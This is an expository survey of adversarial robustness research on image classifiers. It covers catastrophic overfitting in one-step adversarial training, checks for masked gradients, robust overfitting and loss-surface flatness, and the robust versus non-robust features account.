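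The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues could not push it below the published results. Athalye and colleagues believe its gradients are sound, because attacks that follow them succeed on some images and Mądry and colleagues had already run the usual checks for masking. The thermometer network was also adversarially trained, but against a weaker attack designed around the encoding, so its training never included the perturbations that later broke it. Adversarial training protects against the perturbations its own attack can find, so training against a weak attack can leave a network vulnerable to stronger ones.

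### The collapse of one-step training

Training against FGSM can produce a fairly robust network and then destroy its robustness within a single epoch (one pass through the training data). Wong, Rice and Kolter described this collapse in *Fast is better than free* (2020) and named it catastrophic overfitting. The architecture, data and training method are the same before and after the collapse, so it provides a natural experiment on the geometric account.

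Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked such a run with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The training worked for more than twenty epochs. Test accuracy reached 43.5% under FGSM and 40.1% under PGD, and the average loss was never more than 5% higher under PGD than under FGSM. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped to 86.7%.

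The loss surface changed in the same epoch. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around that image. It equals 1 if the loss is linear and is near 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated this kind of run and saved the weights every 25 batches. The collapse took 75 batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Anyone who watched only clean and FGSM accuracy would have thought the network was improving.

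Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, varied the length of the FGSM step on a collapsed network and found the same pattern as in the opening example. Accuracy was low at 2/255 and high at 6/255, so a small change fooled the network even though a larger one in the same direction did not. They call this epsilon overfitting. A one-step attack of fixed length tests the loss at only one distance from the image, and training can lower the loss there without lowering it at shorter distances.

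Qin and colleagues also attacked the networks they had trained with different numbers of PGD steps, which differed in their departure from local linearity, γ. With one or two steps (γ of order 10), accuracy under the multi-targeted attack was 0.0%. With four, eight and sixteen steps (γ of order 0.1), it was 45.9%, 46.0% and 46.1%. Clean accuracy stayed between 83% and 88%. A departure of order 10 is enough to turn a confident right answer into a confident wrong one, because a cross-entropy loss of 10 means the network gives the correct class a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

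Two steps are sometimes enough. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a robust network with two-step PGD at 8/255, using a different training schedule and steps of half the radius. Their two-step runs also collapsed at larger radii, however. The number of steps matters because it affects whether the attack still finds the high losses in the ball.

Local linearity and robustness therefore disappear together, as the geometric account predicts. The collapse does not show which causes the other, because a jagged loss also disables the training attack. The network then trains on images that are no longer adversarial, and might lose its robustness for that reason alone. Another run by Qin and colleagues offers some evidence on this question, although LLR is not a pure test of linearity. Without its slope term and with only two search steps, LLR kept 44.5% accuracy under their strongest attack,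 while ordinary two-step training kept none.

### Remedies and what they imply about the cause

Wong and colleagues' remedy was to start the attack at a random point in the ball. The attack then takes one step of 1.25ε and clips the result to the ball. They suggested that the random start works by making the training perturbations more varied, since plain FGSM produces only corners of the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with ten-step PGD and moving every perturbation to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so training does not need perturbations from the interior.

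They proposed that the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. For d inputs and a step of size α, the expected length satisfies

E‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With ε = 8 and α = 10 levels, this comes to about 7.1 levels per colour value instead of 8. The error of a straight-line approximation grows roughly with the square of the step length, so the approximation is more accurate over a shorter step. If this is why the random start helps, plain FGSM with a step of 7 levels should do equally well. It reached 45.4% robust accuracy, against 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% with the full 8-level step, when all three runs were stopped before any collapse. But the random start only raised the largest perturbation at which one-step training works from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was again 0%.

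GradAlign, the remedy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced, acts on the geometry directly. It adds to the training loss a multiple of

1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))

where η is a random perturbation in the ball. The penalty depends on the direction of the gradient and not on its size. With it, FGSM training avoided collapse even at 32/255, at about three times the usual training time. This is good evidence that loss of local linearity is a necessary link in the collapse. It is weaker evidence that linearity itself makes a network robust, because GradAlign may help mainly by keeping FGSM effective.

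A very small network shows how input gradients can become misaligned. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a single convolutional layer with four filters at 10/255, and it collapsed in the same way. One filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise. Slight noise in the image then switched many of that filter's ReLUs from off to on, which changed the input gradient. Setting the filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The researchers could not find any such filter in deep networks.

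Noise complicates the explanation based on length. De Jorge and colleagues (2022) used stronger noise than Wong and colleagues and dropped the clipping. With noise of up to twice the radius, the typical change is about 12 levels per colour value, about 50% more than in plain FGSM, but training stays stable at radii where FGSM collapses. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) simplified GradAlign in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* and found that they could remove the alignment term and keep only the noise on the image. Teymourian and colleagues attribute the benefit to variety, since a network cannot lower its loss at one fixed distance if the distance keeps changing. This is compatible with the corner experiment, which used a ten-step attack, because variety may make up for a weak search without being necessary when the search is strong.

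Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, started from the observation that one-step training collapses with ℓ∞ attacks but not with ℓ2 attacks. Because FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient g, its step points far away from g if most of g sits in a few pixels. They measure the effective number of inputs that contribute as

PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²

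and the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the FGSM step is √(PR₁/d). If 300 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image contribute, the cosine is 0.31. In their runs PR₁ dropped sharply as the collapse began. Their method, ℓp-FGSM, takes the step

δ_i = ε · sign(g_i) · (|g_i| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1), with 1/p + 1/q = 1

At p = 2 this follows the gradient itself, and as p grows it approaches FGSM. The program chooses p for each image, with lower values when the gradient is more concentrated. They compared four kinds of one-step training on a wide network for CIFAR-10, each averaged over three runs:

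| Training method | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 12/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 84.89% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Random start | 80.14% | 35.77% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Added noise | 74.73% | 41.65% | 30.17% | 22.50% |
| ℓp-FGSM | 79.81% | 42.43% | 32.13% | 25.89% |

At 8/255, ℓp-FGSM's lead over added noise is about as large as the variation between runs, though its clean accuracy is 5 points higher. The random-start figure is fragile, since random-start training collapsed to 0.00% under PGD in another set of runs that Mehouachi and Jabari report at the same radius. The comparison also doesn't isolate gradient concentration as the cause, because lowering p shortens the step too. At p = 16, the step is at most 61% as long as the FGSM step, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation would also predict an improvement.

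### Explanations from 2026

Pan asks why training does not recover once robustness starts to fall. During training, the program kept a running average of past weights, and this average stayed robust throughout the collapse. Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones and recomputed the FGSM attack at each point. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its value. Because the loss changes so little, gradient descent has almost no slope to follow back to the robust weights. This explains the lack of recovery well, but the start of the collapse less well. The loss is nearly flat partly because FGSM becomes less effective along the line, and that masking is what an account of the collapse has to explain.

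One remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops by more than 8 points. Pan added this reset to a more elaborate one-step method that had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. With the reset, none of four runs collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, about the same as the 50.49% from multi-step training with weight averaging. Because there were only four runs, Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. The reset fails for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts along with the weights.

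In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label, and the network can learn to use it. This would explain why a collapsed network sometimes does better on attacked images than on clean ones. At 16/255, one collapsed network had 76.62% accuracy under FGSM and 0.00% under both PGD and AutoAttack. When they added a term that rewards perturbations for differing from their class average, the same method did not collapse and had 14.76% accuracy under AutoAttack. This supports the idea that patterns shared within a class contribute to the collapse, though the term may also help simply by making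 perturbations more varied.

Collapse also seems to depend on how freely training can change the weights. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that FGSM training of a ResNet-50 from scratch collapsed at 8/255 on Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 categories. Fine-tuning only the bias terms of a pretrained network stayed stable at every radius tested below 24/255. Changing a bias term moves the threshold at which a unit switches on but cannot make a filter amplify noise, which fits the result from the four-filter network. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share, but this loss may be a consequence of the collapse.

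These explanations mostly describe different parts of one event, and the timing suggests that the change in geometry is visible first. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradient that FGSM uses with the gradient at the perturbed input it produces, both of which training already computes. In one run, the two gradients began to diverge at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly separated from accuracy under PGD. They use this signal to adjust the step length during training.

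### Checks for false robustness

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradients succeeds more often than one that uses them.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples in a ball where gradient attacks find none.
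- A larger radius does not make the attack more successful.

Thermometer encoding showed one of these signs in its designers' own evaluation. Adversarial examples made for a different network cut its accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full access to the network only cut it to 80%. Teymourian and colleagues' collapsed network showed another sign: FGSM did less damage at a perturbation size of 6/255 than at 2/255. Iterative attacks can also miss the problem if they take too few steps. Pan's collapsed network kept 86% accuracy against three steps of PGD, but ten steps revealed the failure. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free search that covers some of these cases.

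All these tests report an average over ordinary images. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, look for the weakest places instead. They take training images that lie close to the decision boundary, judged by

m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖₁

which is the worst-case margin of the linear case with the margin's gradient in place of the weights. They relabel each image with the most likely wrong class and train the network as usual. These mislabelled images are the canaries. For every canary whose false label the network has learned, an attack then tries to restore the original label within the ball.

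They replaced 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images in this way and trained a ResNet-18 against PGD at 8/255. The network learned 67.40% of the false labels, and the attack reversed 91.10% of those, most of them within 4/255. An ordinary attack succeeded on only 36.82% of correctly classified test images. The canaries would be expected to flip more easily, because they sit near the boundary by design and the attack moves them back towards their true class, so the gap does not mean that the network's robust accuracy of 51.31% was false. The audit does show that networks with similar average robustness can differ on particular images. A TRADES network had a robust accuracy of 49.79%, but the attack reversed only 64.29% of its canaries.

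Jung and Szyller also audited two kinds of certified network. The attack never restored a label inside a canary's certified radius, but the canaries' radii had become much smaller. In one of the two kinds, they averaged 0.061, compared with 0.449 for ordinary images.

A network without a certificate can pass all of these checks and still have adversarial examples in the ball. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack refutes a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Each check searches a limited number of points with a particular method, and training may have made errors hard for that method to find too. In one of Pan's collapsed runs, accuracy under ten-step PGD remained high on the held-out images used for monitoring, even though the network was no longer robust on the test images.

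## Flatness in weight space and robust overfitting

A network can withstand strong attacks on its training images and still fail against the same attacks on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this gap in robustness widens when adversarial training runs long. When they repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when the learning rate first dropped. By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%, although the adversarial loss on the training images was still decreasing, a pattern Rice and colleagues named robust overfitting.

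In ordinary training, extra epochs rarely harm test accuracy. In adversarial training, Rice and colleagues found that they reduced robust test accuracy on four datasets and under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. This robust overfitting differs from the collapse seen in one-step training because it also occurs with multi-step PGD, and the network still resists PGD on its training images.

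The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the epoch that did best on held-out images. With early stopping, plain adversarial training reached 57.7% robust accuracy, slightly above the 56.6% reported for TRADES under the same attack. TRADES dropped to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues ran it to the end, so part of its apparent advantage came from stopping early. Weight decay and two kinds of data augmentation did not clearly improve on early stopping. Only a large set of extra images, combined with early stopping, gave a significant gain.

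### Two kinds of flatness

One proposed explanation of robust overfitting involves weight-space flatness, which is how little the loss rises when the weights change, rather than input curvature. Training and test images give slightly different loss surfaces over the weights, so their minima lie slightly apart. In a flat valley this offset raises the test loss only a little, but in a sharp one the test loss can be much higher than the training loss. This argument is about generalization to new images, and it applies to both clean and adversarial losses.

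A linear model connects the two kinds of flatness. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, start from the observation that a change to the input has the same effect on the score as some change to the weights. For a perturbation r of an image x, the equivalent weight change v is

w·(x + r) = (w + v)·x, where v = (w·r / ‖x‖²) x

It follows that ‖v‖/‖w‖ is at most ‖r‖/‖x‖. If the values in a CIFAR-10 image are around 0.5, the image has an ℓ2 length of about 27.7. The largest perturbation at 8/255 has length 1.74, so it corresponds to a weight change of at most 6.3%. If no weight change up to that size raises the loss on this image much, no perturbation in the ball does either.

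But v depends on the image, while flatness measures usually average the loss over many images, so a weight change that ruins the prediction for one image may barely affect the average. In a deep network, the nonlinear layers complicate the argument further.

### Flatness among networks trained at the same radius

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) measured how the adversarial loss changes when the weights of adversarially trained networks are moved in random directions, running PGD again at every step. Up to the best epoch, the loss surface was flat and the gap between training and test robustness was small. Afterwards the surface became sharper as the gap grew, until the network resisted attack on 84% of training images but only 43% of test images. TRADES, early stopping and two other methods all gave flatter surfaces and smaller gaps than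 plain adversarial training.

However, the flattest network was not the most robust. Early stopping gave the flattest surface, but robust accuracy on the training images was only about 60%, so even with a small gap between training and test accuracy, robust test accuracy was lower than with some other methods. Flatness can narrow this gap, but it does not make the network more robust on its training images.

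To test whether flatness helps, Wu and colleagues trained for it directly. Their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), adds a second attack to each training step. The program first finds adversarial images with PGD. It then moves the weights a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss on the whole batch, subject to a limit for each layer l:

‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖

With γ = 0.005, no layer's weights change by more than 0.5% of their norm. The program computes the training gradient at the perturbed weights, then applies it to the original weights. One step of adversarial weight perturbation per update is enough, and it adds about 8% to training time.

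For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, AWP raised robust accuracy under PGD at the end of training from 44.4% to 54.7%. In a related run with a smaller γ, the best accuracy at any epoch rose less, from 52.8% to 55.4%. Under AutoAttack, AWP improved the accuracy of a wide network trained with TRADES from 53.1% to 56.2%. Small random weight changes did not help, and large ones made the network hard to train. A larger γ of 0.02 in AWP gave the flattest surface and the smallest gap between robustness on training and test images, but robustness fell on both.

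Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, replaced pictures of the loss surface with a number:

E_ν[L_adv(w + ν)] − L_adv(w)

L_adv is the adversarial loss, and ν is a random weight change up to half as large as the weights in each layer. Lower values mean a flatter surface. The change is scaled to the weights because a ReLU network computes the same function if one layer's weights double and the next layer's halve. The largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian, a common measure of sharpness, changes under such rescaling. When Stutz and colleagues rescaled their baseline network without changing its robustness, the eigenvalue fell from 1,990 to 505 under one rescaling and rose to 7,936 under another.

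Across many networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this measure and adversarial test loss was 0.85, but only 0.54 when the measure used the worst weight change instead of the average one. Some of the correlation may come from confidence, since a network with large differences between its scores has a higher loss for each mistake and may also be more sensitive to weight changes.

The same experiments suggest that flatness matters mostly through robust overfitting. Stutz and colleagues divided 19 training methods into three groups by robust accuracy at the end of training. The best group averaged 45.7% and the worst 39.0%, and the best group's surfaces were about three times as flat. With early stopping, the averages were 46.4% and 45.6%, so almost all of the difference arose late in training. Entropy-SGD, a method that seeks flat minima, gave the flattest surface, but with early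 stopping it was 2.3 points less robust than plain adversarial training.

### Sharper surfaces at larger radii

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that adversarial training makes the loss surface sharper. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at radii of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and found that the 20 largest eigenvalues of the weight Hessian rose with the radius, even after adjusting for the scale of the loss.

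Their explanation is that a small weight change can make the worst perturbation jump to a different part of the ball. Take a model with one weight θ, an input of 1 and a loss of log(1 + exp(θx)). An attacker who can move the input by up to 0.6 will raise the input to 1.6 if θ is positive and lower it to 0.4 if θ is negative. The slope of the adversarial loss therefore jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 as θ increases through 0, a difference equal to the attack radius. Liu and colleagues saw a related effect in full networks. The perturbations found by PGD changed a great deal when they moved the weights along the most curved direction, but stayed similar when they moved the weights in a random direction.

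Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, derived nonzero Hessian eigenvalues of ε/(2‖w‖) for a linear classifier under ℓ2 attacks, so sharpness grows in proportion to the radius. The proof assumes that the loss gradient vanishes for each image separately. At finite weights, this would require every image to lie along the weight vector and have length ε, which real images do not. Their experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof. In a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the largest eigenvalues grew almost linearly with ε. ResNet-18s also had sharper surfaces at larger radii, and the gap between training and test accuracy widened:

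| Radius for training and attack | 0 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 99.00% | 81.90% | 63.81% | 50.83% | 47.56% |
| Test accuracy | 93.89% | 69.73% | 50.98% | 36.69% | 25.61% |
| Gap in points | 5.11 | 12.17 | 12.83 | 14.14 | 21.95 |

Two earlier studies compared ordinary and adversarial training by inspecting plots of the loss surface. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries*, Prabhu, Xu and colleagues (2019) expected adversarial training to flatten the surface, but the ordinary network's surface looked the smoothest. They made one fixed adversarial example per image and fine-tuned an already trained network on these and the clean images, an unusual method that they warned could affect the result. The network with the sharpest surface had only 12.1% accuracy under PGD, compared with 75.2% under FGSM, so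 it was not robust in the usual sense.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, compared two ResNets with about 90% clean accuracy. Under attack, one fell to 0.0% accuracy and the other to 44.71%. Their loss surfaces looked alike when plotted against changes in the weights, but clearly different when plotted against changes in the input image. Yu and colleagues concluded that robustness depends on the geometry of the input space.

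### Whether the findings conflict

Most of the disagreement disappears once one separates comparisons at a single radius from comparisons across radii. Wu and colleagues and Stutz and colleagues mainly compared networks trained at 8/255, where flatter surfaces went with smaller gaps. Liu and colleagues and Yamada and colleagues changed the radius, which also changed the loss function whose surface they measured. A larger radius can make every surface sharper while the flatter networks at each radius still generalise better. Yamada and colleagues' results also agree with Wu and colleagues' main finding that sharper surfaces and larger gaps appear together.

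In Liu and colleagues' comparison across radii, an ordinary network has the flattest surface but almost no robustness at 8/255, so a robust network need not have a flatter surface than a fragile one. Weight-space flatness helps to explain why some adversarially trained networks keep more of their robustness on new images, but not why adversarial training produces robustness. Input geometry remains the better explanation for that.

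The plots are harder to reconcile. Wu and colleagues say earlier researchers got negative results because they changed the weights but reused adversarial examples made for the original ones. Reusing examples underestimates the adversarial loss, which would make a surface look too flat. This could explain why Yu and colleagues saw no difference, but not why Prabhu and colleagues saw sharper surfaces. Stutz and colleagues also showed that plots can mislead, because some changes to training improved robustness but made the surface look less flat.

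A direct test would train several networks at each of several radii and attack them all at the same radius. Stutz and colleagues' experiments provide only limited evidence of this kind. A network trained at 9/255 was 1.9 points more robust than the baseline against attacks at 8/255. Its surface was slightly sharper than the baseline's by the average measure and slightly flatter by the worst-case measure.

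### Flat regions where the network is wrong

Walter and colleagues examined what flatness at a single image can guarantee. They split a network into a feature extractor φ, which turns the image into a list of features, and a final weight matrix w, which turns the features into class scores. They measure relative sharpness as the squared size of w times the trace of the Hessian of the loss with respect to w. For cross-entropy, this has a closed form:

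κ = ‖w‖² · Σ_j p_j(1 − p_j) · Σ_i φ_i²

Here p_j is the probability the network gives to class j. The middle factor is large when the network is unsure and close to zero when it is confident. With two classes, it is 0.5 at probabilities of 50% and 50%, 0.18 at 90% and 10%, and about 0.02 at 99% and 1%. If the weights and features stay the same, going from complete uncertainty to 99% confidence makes the loss 25 times flatter. The correct label does not appear in the formula, so the loss is equally flat whether a confident prediction is right or wrong.

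If the curvature vanishes at the output, it also vanishes in every earlier layer, because ReLU units add no curvature except at their kinks. This argument does not cover transformers, where attention can add curvature.

To relate κ to attacks, Walter and colleagues apply the linear argument to the features. Suppose that φ changes by at most L times the change in the image and that the feature vector has length at least r. An image perturbation of length δ then has the same effect as a relative change of at most Lδ/r in the final weights. At a minimum the first-order term vanishes, and expanding the loss gives

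loss increase ≤ (L²δ²/2r²) κ + (L⁶δ³/24r³) km

where k and m are the dimensions of the final weight matrix. A smaller κ allows a larger δ before the loss can rise by a given amount τ. But the second term remains even when κ is zero, so the guaranteed radius never exceeds

(r/L) · (24τ / (kmL³))^(1/3)

In this sense, flatness gives local but not global robustness. The bound is too loose to certify robustness in practice. It also does not prove that adversarial examples exist beyond the guaranteed radius. The evidence for that comes from experiments.

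Walter and colleagues multiplied the final weights of a trained ResNet-18 by factors from 0.25 to 50 and followed a weak ℓ2 attack step by step. With larger factors, the loss stayed nearly flat for longer and then rose abruptly. As with the earlier linear classifier, this rescaling did not move the decision boundary. The flat regions were still too small to prevent wrong predictions.

Walter and colleagues also measured relative sharpness during a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255. It peaked near the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept climbing. The attack had moved the image into a flat region where the network was confidently wrong, which they call the "Uncanny Valley". A flat loss at one point is therefore no evidence that the prediction there is correct. These networks had ordinary training, so the experiment does not show how often adversarially trained networks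 behave this way. It also does not contradict Stutz and colleagues, who measured the adversarial loss averaged over many images.

### Curvature of the activation function

The activation function offers another way to change the weight surface. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how sharply a smooth activation function σ bends. For a network with one hidden layer and a squared loss, the second derivative of the loss with respect to a hidden weight is

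(a σ′(z) x)² + (f − y) a σ″(z) x²

where x is the input to that weight, z is the total input to the unit, a is the unit's outgoing weight, and f − y is the prediction error. A larger σ″ can therefore make the loss surface more curved, especially when errors are large, as they often are in adversarial training.

They adversarially trained ResNet-18s with three families of activation functions and evaluated them with AutoAttack at 8/255. In all three families, robust accuracy peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. The same range worked best with two other adversarial training methods, a wider network and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The best function, with a largest second derivative of 7, reached 54.79% robust accuracy, compared with 51.37% for ReLU, whose kink has infinite curvature, and 51.69% for GELU, whose largest second derivative is about 0.8.

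Each setting had only one training run, so the exact limits of 4 and 10 are uncertain. The repeated pattern does make a peak in this region more credible. Other properties of the activation function also matter. ELU is also smooth and has a largest second derivative of 1.0, slightly above GELU's, but it reached only 43.11%.

Yu, Su and Zhu attribute the peak to a trade-off: below 4 the network is too close to linear to learn well, and above 10 the weight surface becomes too sharp. Their measure of weight curvature was lowest between 4 and 10, but they took it from networks with ordinary training. Changing σ″ also changes how the loss curves as the image moves, which could explain the gain in robustness instead.

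## Robust and non-robust features

The geometric account describes how steeply the loss rises around an image. Another account holds that adversarial training changes which patterns in the image the network responds to. An ordinary network uses any pattern that helps predict the label, including non-robust features, which a small perturbation can reverse. Adversarial training makes the network rely on these features less.

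### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows the effect with a simple distribution. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature x_1 equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

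With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean, 0.03y, but a standard deviation of only 1/√d = 0.01, because independent noise mostly cancels. Its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. This moves each one's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the accuracy of their average falls to 0.13%. The attacker can't reverse the sign of x_1, which would take a change of more than 1. The earlier rule for linear classifiers gives the same result, since a weak feature's average association with the label is 0.03, below ε, and the strong feature's is 0.9, above it.

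Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier, linear or not, escapes the conflict. Against an attacker with ε ≥ 2η,

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) · clean error

With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% has at most 19%. This is because an input with x_1 = +1 and weak features typical of −1 can come from either class. In clean data it comes from class −1 when the strong feature is wrong, which happens 5% of the time. Under attack it comes from class +1 when the strong feature is right, which happens 95% of the time. The classifier cannot distinguish these cases, so each point of clean accuracy it gains by following the weak features lowers robust accuracy by 19 points.

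Ordinary training of a standard linear classifier (a support vector machine) on similar data provably gives over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives an accuracy of p on both measures. Linear classifiers trained to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens behaved similarly. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels weakly associated with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels whose association fell below a threshold. Ordinary training on only the well-associated pixels also produced a robust classifier.

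### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Stutz, Hein and Schiele objected in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) that such perturbations do not produce proper adversarial examples. The objection is plausible in the example above. If an attacked input has x_1 = +1 and weak features that average −0.03, the odds that a clean input like it belongs to class −1 are about 3.5 million to one. Calling the classifier's answer an error assumes that the attack leaves the true label unchanged. That is reasonable for a photograph that still looks like a cat, but the toy distribution has no human observer to judge the label.

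*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) disputes that the trade-off is intrinsic to image classification. In standard test sets, images of different classes lie far enough apart that a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, but answered that current networks may still get part of their accuracy from fragile patterns and lose it when training removes those patterns. The theorem therefore proves that a trade-off can be inherent in data, but does not establish that one is inherent in photographs. The effect of adversarial training also depends on the size of the training set, since it raised clean accuracy on MNIST when there were few training images and lowered it when there were more.

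### Ordinary training on a robust network's features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made the idea general. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, a feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] is positive. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive under the worst perturbation of each image:

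E[ min over δ in the ball of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful on clean data but fails this test.

If non-robust features make networks vulnerable, ordinary training on data without them should produce a robust network. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. For each training image x, they took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps to produce activations similar to x's in the robust network's last hidden layer. They gave the resulting image the label of x. The starting image was unrelated to that label, so mainly the features that the robust network uses should predict it. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the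 robust one.

| Training images | Training method | Clean | ℓ2 radius 0.25 | ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Built from the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Built from the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row never trained on adversarial examples, yet it kept 48% accuracy at radius 0.25. Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation, because PGD attacks of up to 2,500 steps lowered that accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. The result also held when the new network had a different architecture from the robust one, so the images do not merely encode the robust network's weights.

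Still, the new network was much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Part of the shortfall comes from the difference between constructed and real images. In a similar run, robust accuracy was 62.49% on new images constructed the same way and 48.27% on the original test images.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

To test whether non-robust features are enough to classify new images, Ilyas and colleagues made a dataset in which only those features should match the label. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and assigned each training image a target class. They then used PGD to alter each image within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 until the network predicted the target, and labelled the altered image with that target. In one version, the target was random. In the other, it was always the next class in the list, so cats were labelled "deer", dogs were labelled "frog", and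 every label looked wrong to a person.

New networks trained on these datasets still classified 63.3% of the original test images correctly with random targets and 43.7% with next-class targets, where guessing would give 10%. The next-class result is more surprising because a network that had learned from what a person sees would call a test cat a deer, yet the new network gave such shifted answers on only 16.2% of test images. When the perturbations came from a robust network instead, 5.8% of answers were correct and 65.5% were shifted.

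Apart from the perturbation, the altered cat images have little in common with images of real deer. If a network trained on them can recognise real deer, the perturbation must contain something that images of real deer also have.

### Objections and answers

The journal *Distill* published several comments on this work. In one, *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Gabriel Goh tested whether the perturbations also carried faint robust features. A linear classifier restricted to ten robust features reached 23.5% on the original test images after training on the random-target dataset, but only 6.81%, below chance, after training on the next-class dataset. Some of the 63.3% accuracy with random targets may therefore come from robust features, so the 43.7% with next-class targets is stronger evidence for non-robust features. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019),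 the original team replied that they had designed the next-class version partly to rule out such leakage.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) also shows a gap in the definition, since a robust feature mixed with a fragile, useless pattern can count as useful and non-robust. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this but argued that such mixtures cannot explain the next-class result, because an attack would reverse only the useless part and the new network would then link the robust part to the wrong label.

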